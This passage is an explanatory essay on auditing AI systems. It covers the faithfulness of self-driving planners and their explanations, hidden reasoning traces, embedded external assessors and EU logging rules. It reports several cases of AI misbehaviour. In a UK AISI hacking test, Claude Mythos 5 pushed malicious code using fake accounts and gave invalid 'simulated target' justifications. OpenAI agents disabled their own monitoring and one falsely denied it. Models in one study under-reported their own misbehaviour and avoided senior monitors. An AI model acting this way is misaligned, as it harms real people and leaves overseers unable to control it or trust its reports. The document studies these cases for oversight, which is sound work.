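The readable interface therefore came with a gain of almost 10 points over UniAD's learned planner. That gain is too large to be luck, and Look had tuned the planners on other data. But seven of the sixteen planners did worse than UniAD's, so handwritten planning is not reliably better. WA-JEPA's lead of about three points also doesn't measure how much performance is lost to readability, because its perception differs as well.

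The substitution also works as an audit. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, which shows that UniAD had detected enough to avoid the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look doesn't establish whether perception or planning was at fault. Running the planners on the simulator's true object positions would help separate the two.

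The textbook planner improved most on UniAD's planner in scenarios with parked and oncoming cars. In scenarios with a parked car, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times out of 80 and the textbook planner 13 times. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when another car deliberately steered into its path. It relies on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't include the turn, so it couldn't react to signs that the other car was turning.

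HUGSIM may overstate this planner's performance, because it doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane and the planner often has to go around obstacles. UniAD is also an older model. Newer learned systems have scored as high as 54.7 in other versions of HUGSIM, but UniAD's score ranges from about 26 to 35 across those versions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Another closed-loop benchmark, nuPlan, gives every planner the true positions of objects and a detailed map, so it tests planning alone. On its standard scenarios, in which other cars react, the handwritten PDM-Closed scored 92.1 and the learned Diffusion Planner scored 82.8. Adding handwritten refinement to Diffusion Planner raised its score to 92.9. This combination also led on a set of harder scenarios, scoring 82.0, compared with 79.3 for Look's best handwritten planner and 69.2 for Diffusion Planner alone.

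Structure can help during training too. In *DiffE2E* (2025), training perception and planning together from the start gave a closed-loop score of 18.2, 78% lower than training perception first. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* found that narrowing the interface between perception and planning, by compressing the features passed to the planner, made driving more robust. However, compressed features are no easier for people to read.

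### Driverless miles

Simulators can't reproduce everything that happens on real roads. By December 2025, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and it reported a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million miles, though its post that month didn't include a new crash rate. These figures all come from the company's own posts.

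Tesla started driverless service much later. In early 2026, Elluswamy said the company's robotaxis were operating in Austin, Texas, without a safety driver, according to a profile published with *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023). The profile describes a single network that uses only cameras and no detailed maps.

Waymo's figure is good evidence that a hybrid can drive safely where Waymo operates, but it compares Waymo with human drivers, so it can't show that the hybrid is safer than a single network. A comparison with Tesla wouldn't settle this either, because Waymo has lidar, radar and detailed maps, and each company chooses its own streets, speeds and weather conditions. If Waymo had fewer crashes, the reason could be that lidar detects pedestrians in the dark, regardless of how the planner uses that information.

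Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, uses a compound design that relies mainly on cameras. Comparing it with Tesla would reduce the effect of sensor differences, but not of differences in roads and supervision. When a human supervisor takes over before a mistake becomes a crash, the crash rate measures the human and the software together.

Serious crashes are also rare. Suppose one design had a serious crash every 20 million miles and another every 30 million (invented figures). After 200 million miles each, the first would have had about ten crashes and the second about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

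A fair test would put both kinds of software in identical cars and randomly assign them to the same routes. Waymo could run a cheaper but more limited test using its own records, by simulating what would have happened if the car had followed each path that the validation layer rejected. This would estimate how many crashes the layer prevents, but not how the whole design compares with a single network.

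### Whether the planner uses the objects

An object list can be accurate and still have no influence on the path. In a hybrid, the encoder turns sensor data into embeddings $e$, and a decoder turns these into a readable list $D(e)$. The planner may receive both. But the list contains nothing that wasn't already in the embeddings, so for any planner $P$ that uses both there is an equivalent planner $P'$ that uses only the embeddings:

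$$a = P\big(e, D(e)\big) = P'(e).$$

A diagram with an arrow from the objects to the planner therefore doesn't show that the planner depends on them. Neither of Waymo's posts describes an experiment that tested whether changing the objects changed the path.

Experiments on research models give reasons to doubt that a self-driving system's perception outputs show an auditor how well it drives. *MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of a baseline model's perception modules barely reduced its performance, and suggests that the planner had never learned to use those outputs properly. In *DriveMamba* (2026), enlarging one part of the network improved its driving but slightly reduced its accuracy in detecting objects. An auditor who measured only detection accuracy would therefore have thought the larger model was worse. The paper tentatively suggests that the model had learned to notice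 what mattered for its own path, not everything in the scene.

An experiment on real roads gives the clearest example. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, built a system called CW-Net at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional. MIT News reported its publication in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net makes an existing planner act only through named concepts, such as "Close to Cyclist", and shows the active concepts on a display. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes two tests in which the display corrected what people had assumed:

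- The car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "Approaching Stopped Vehicle", although there was no vehicle.
- The car detected a cyclist and stopped. The display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and later analysis found that a backup safety system had applied the brakes.

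In the cone test, the explanation was faithful even though the planner was wrong about the road. The cyclist test shows how an object list can mislead. Anyone who saw the cyclist on the list and then felt the car brake would have credited the planner with responding to the cyclist. But the planner had ignored the cyclist, so it was sensible for the safety driver to become more careful around cyclists, as he or she did.

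Motional reports that CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1% compared with leading algorithms. This suggests that a planner can depend on readable concepts with little loss of performance, but the road tests used an early experimental planner with known gaps. A stronger planner might rely on more details that the named concepts don't cover.

Waymo's validation layer could similarly let the object list affect the car's driving even if the decoder ignored the list, for example by rejecting a path that would hit a detected cyclist. An auditor would need a log of the proposed path, the layer's decision and the path the car followed. To test the decoder itself, the auditor could delete a cyclist from the object list, leave the embeddings unchanged, and see whether the proposed path changes. For comparison, the auditor could make a harmless edit, such as deleting a parked car on a distant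 side street.

### Cars that state their reasons

Some newer driving models write a short explanation before they choose a path. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the explanation matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 driving scenes with explanations written by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had already seen the path the human driver went on to take, so its explanations were of a known answer.

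After training, Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's explanation with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. A version that received no camera images and wrote no explanation scored 92.5. Without information about the car's own motion and route, the score fell to 79.2. When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, the model reversed its planned turn, but in every output they inspected, the written explanation still supported the original direction.

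The contradictions are strong evidence that the explanation didn't control the path. The scores are weaker evidence, because if a blind model can score 92.5, a model hardly needs to understand the scene to do well on the benchmark, so it has little need to use an explanation either.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, the July 2026 study of robot-control models, tried to train this weakness away in driving. The study defines mechanistic faithfulness by what happens when someone changes a written step. The model writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$, then produces an action $a$. If $o$ is what the model observes and someone replaces step $k$ with $z_k'$, a faithful model satisfies

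$$p\big(a \mid do(z_k = z_k'),\, o,\, z_{<k}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:3}\,\sim\, p(\cdot \mid z_k')}\big[\,p(a \mid z_3)\,\big].$$

If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", that change has to carry through the later steps and make the car turn right. The camera image must not be able to influence the car's path by any other route.

Training a model to meet that condition directly is impractical, so the researchers trained it to be consistent instead. They checked five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path carries out the decision. If the judge were perfect, a faithful model would pass all five checks, but so would a model that chose its path first and then wrote a matching explanation.

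Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled examples of consistent and inconsistent links, and the researchers used them to train a smaller model, called Pinocchio, as a critic. Its accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87%. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the driving model for small path errors and for links that Pinocchio found consistent. With $c(u,v)$ for Pinocchio's estimate that steps $u$ and $v$ are consistent, and $\lambda_{u,v}$ for the weight of each link, the objective was

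$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\text{path error} + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v)\Big].$$

The main results come from replaying about 20,000 German driving scenes, after training on American ones.

| Training | Path error (lower is better) | Fully consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
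| Reward for the path and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency raised it by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding the path alone, but increased the path error by about 4%, and by 3% on American scenes. Rewarding explanations that matched an expert's produced most of the same improvement in consistency, with a slightly smaller increase in path error. Another version based the reward on what happened when the researchers swapped the model's reasoning. This is closer to the definition of faithfulness, but only 43.9% of that version's explanations were fully consistent.

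Gemini both labeled Pinocchio's training data and judged these results, so the model may have learned Gemini's particular standards. A purely artificial gain is unlikely, however, because Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

The study also tested whether consistency helps in emergencies. The researchers edited hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model gave a suitable explanation and a matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a leading open driving model. The study reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five successes against three, which could easily be chance.

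When paths and explanations were scored separately, the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, but its explanation did so in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the path suited a hazard that the explanation failed to address. Some of those paths may have been suitable by luck. Otherwise, information about the hazard must have reached the path without passing through the explanation.

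## What outside auditors of leading models are allowed to see

The researchers who tested these driving models ran the models themselves, so they could read and edit every explanation. Customers of a leading language model usually can't, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer decides how much of its reasoning to send back.

### What customers receive

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning of their leading models and offer summaries instead. OpenAI has kept the raw text from customers since it released o1 in 2024. It lets customers store the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with their next request, so the model can continue where it stopped. These customers have the complete trace and pay for every token, but can't read it.

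Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its reasoning in full. Three months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic had a smaller model summarize long reasoning and told customers who needed the raw text to contact its sales team. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, Anthropic's programming interface has returned no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally show their full reasoning.

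In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the raw text as reasons for hiding its models' reasoning. The monitoring argument is that if a company showed the text to customers, it would want the text to be polite and follow content rules, and training the model to write that way could remove what monitors look for, much as Google's accidental penalty did. Hiding the reasoning may therefore keep it more informative, but only for people inside the company.

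The competitive worry is that rivals will train models on the text, a practice called distillation. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it includes the steps that lead to an answer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own, but they show why it wants to protect model output.

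Losing part of a lead over competitors is a commercial cost of disclosure, not a capability cost. It is a stronger reason to withhold the text from the public than from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

A summary serves an auditor poorly because, like the solutions that Kim and Lee's translator rewrote, it can leave out something that influenced the answer. The auditor can't tell whether the model or the summarizer omitted it.

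### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions.

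Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop methods for examining what models do internally.

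| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they can read | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who decides on publication | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Each assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay |

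METR's access at Anthropic is broader, which matters because an assessor with a fixed scope has to know in advance where to look. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. OpenAI's arrangement involves four groups with different methods, so the others are more likely to catch what one group misses. Both arrangements go further than OpenAI's earlier arrangement for GPT-5, in which outside teams tested the model for particular risks, such as scheming and offensive cybersecurity.

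Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

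### What redaction leaves for the public

METR's largest published result from its work at Anthropic so far is an estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

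Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. For this assessment, it could redact anything that wasn't public, which is much broader than the narrow categories of redaction it announced in October. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied.

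These redactions matter more than usual because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but anyone without access has to rely on METR's description. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Other redactions have been much less important. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redactions. It judged that publishing any of them would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how auditable a report is, unless someone who has read the redacted passages can describe what they contribute.

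METR has also used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Earlier in the year, several developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Leading developers can therefore show raw reasoning to an outsider without showing it to their customers or rivals. A system that METR can audit fairly well may still be barely auditable for everyone else, who must trust METR's judgment as well as the record.

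### A hacking test that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of models' hacking abilities, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute didn't need a company's permission to read the records for its inquiry because it had run the test itself.

The models were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found ten in which a model acted against real people or organizations without permission. Those runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

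In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The records showed what Mythos 5 had done, but not why. Its reasoning often included the claim that the people it targeted were simulated and part of the test, which suggested an innocent explanation. If this belief had led to the attack, the model should have held back once it knew a target was real.

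### Replaying the test with different facts

AISI tested that explanation by rebuilding the scenario as a simulation and changing the facts given to the model, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains. In one version, the model learned that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This is an intervention test on a stated reason, and the quantity of interest is

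$$\Delta = P(\text{attack} \mid \text{told that the target is real}) - P(\text{attack} \mid \text{not told}).$$

If the model attacked because it thought the target was simulated, $\Delta$ should be clearly below zero, but the information did not lower the attack rate.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it told the investigators, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Someone who had only interviewed the model would have expected it not to attack.

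There are at least two ways to interpret the replays. Mythos 5 may have attacked regardless of whether it thought the target was real. Or it may not have believed the new information, and rightly, since the replays were simulations. Its answers to direct questions count against the second interpretation, because it often accepted that real people would suffer. But a direct question also draws attention to harm, which the model may not have considered while working on a long technical task. Asking the question during the task, just before the attack, would help separate these possibilities.

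Under either interpretation, the written reasoning predicted the model's actions poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's justifications for treating people as simulated were often invalid, and saw similar results in models from other companies. The pattern resembles post-rationalization, although the replays can't show whether the model decided to attack before or after it wrote the justification.

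Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads "this person is simulated" may dismiss an attack as harmless. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, and the analysis examines the most serious one in detail, then the other eight. Anthropic did not accept the model's stated belief as an excuse for its conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty".

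Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Investigators could limit the comparison to runs where the models didn't mention a test, but a model may recognize one without mentioning it.

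Anthropic and AISI each have a reason to prefer certain explanations of the incident. Anthropic would benefit if its training had fixed the problem. AISI designed the test and acknowledges that its choices partly enabled the behavior, so it would look better if most of the fault lay with the model. Both published analyses of the same incident, which helps readers see where they agree.

Incidents that happen in a company's own tests are harder for outsiders to investigate. Anthropic found four earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but, because of a configuration error, was connected to the open internet. METR is investigating these under an agreement that gives it wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can therefore look for cases that Anthropic missed, which it could not do if it saw only transcripts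 the company had chosen.

### When agents report on themselves

An auditor without access to the records might ask the system what it did, but the answer may be false. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI could tell that the denial was false only because it had evidence other than the agent's word.

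Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often models report their own misbehavior. They gave four open-weight models tools for alerting a human or AI monitor. They then tried to provoke three kinds of misbehavior, with 50 cases of each, such as adopting a hinted answer to a math problem or tailoring financial advice to a user's age. They used GPT-5 to identify which cases the model should have reported, based on the complete session, including the reasoning.

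| Instruction to the model | Reports as a share of cases that warranted one |
|---|---|
| Use the tools if you judge it necessary | About 16% |
| Use a tool at least once | About 87% |
| Using a tool improves your evaluation | About 147% |

The figure of 147% is possible because the models also reported cases that GPT-5 rated harmless. Under pressure, they filed more reports, but mostly about trivial matters. They never reported a case that GPT-5 rated highly severe, and almost never one of medium severity.

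Golchin and Wetter interpret the low rate as unwillingness, because the models use tools well in other tasks. But a model may be good at using tools and still not notice that a hint changed its answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the cases depend on GPT-5's judgment. The models' choice of monitor is better evidence of a preference. When offered an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human monitors, with otherwise identical descriptions, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior human and almost never the lead.

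Whether a system withholds a case of misbehavior or fails to detect it, the auditor doesn't get a report. If a system reports only one case in six, and none of the worst, its reports understate how often it misbehaves and how badly.

### Logs that the agent can't change

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to judge agents without relying on the agents' own reports. The software around the agent records every tool call, every file or record the agent opens, and every message between agents. It also saves the state of the environment before and after the run. The rules for judging the run stay hidden from the agent until the run ends.

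They tested ten agent setups on 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. An agent could give a correct and harmless answer after opening records it had no permission to see, which a check of the answer alone would miss. The scoring therefore multiplies the result by how well the agent respected its limits:

$$\text{score} = A \times (0.7\,C + 0.15\,V + 0.15\,P),$$

where $A$ is the share of limits respected, weighted by severity, $C$ is task completion, $V$ is the validity of the individual actions, and $P$ is stability when something goes wrong. An agent that did everything else perfectly but had an $A$ of 0.6 would score 0.6. Completing more tasks did not reliably go with safer conduct, and violations accumulated as runs grew longer.

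Such a log can prove that an agent opened a forbidden file, but somebody must first specify which files are forbidden. Each HarnessAudit task lists about 28 forbidden tools on average. Writing such lists is practical for a benchmark but harder for an assistant that handles any request.

Logs are better evidence than self-reports only if the agent can't alter them. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior. That month, it also reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week test at Anthropic in March had also found some. An assessor who relies on a company's logs therefore needs to know which people or AI systems could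 have changed them.

### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category includes many systems used for hiring, education, law enforcement and assessing people's creditworthiness. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale. The companies that build and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Authorities can demand access to the logs with a reasoned request.

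Among high-risk systems, the Act lists required log fields only for those that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act doesn't require logs to include a chain of thought or to be public.

A bank could therefore keep a compliant log of its loan decisions that didn't reveal whether an applicant's ethnicity had influenced one of them. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether a system has violated fundamental rights, Article 77 of the Act allows the public bodies that protect those rights to ask the market regulator to organize technical tests of the system. These could include rerunning a decision with only the applicant's ethnicity changed.

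These duties, including the logging requirement, were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A leading language model isn't in itself a high-risk system, but a company can use one to build such a system. Separate rules cover the models, and their developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model, to demand access to it, including its source code, and to fine a developer that refuses. Unlike METR's access at Anthropic, the Commission's access doesn't depend on the developer's consent.
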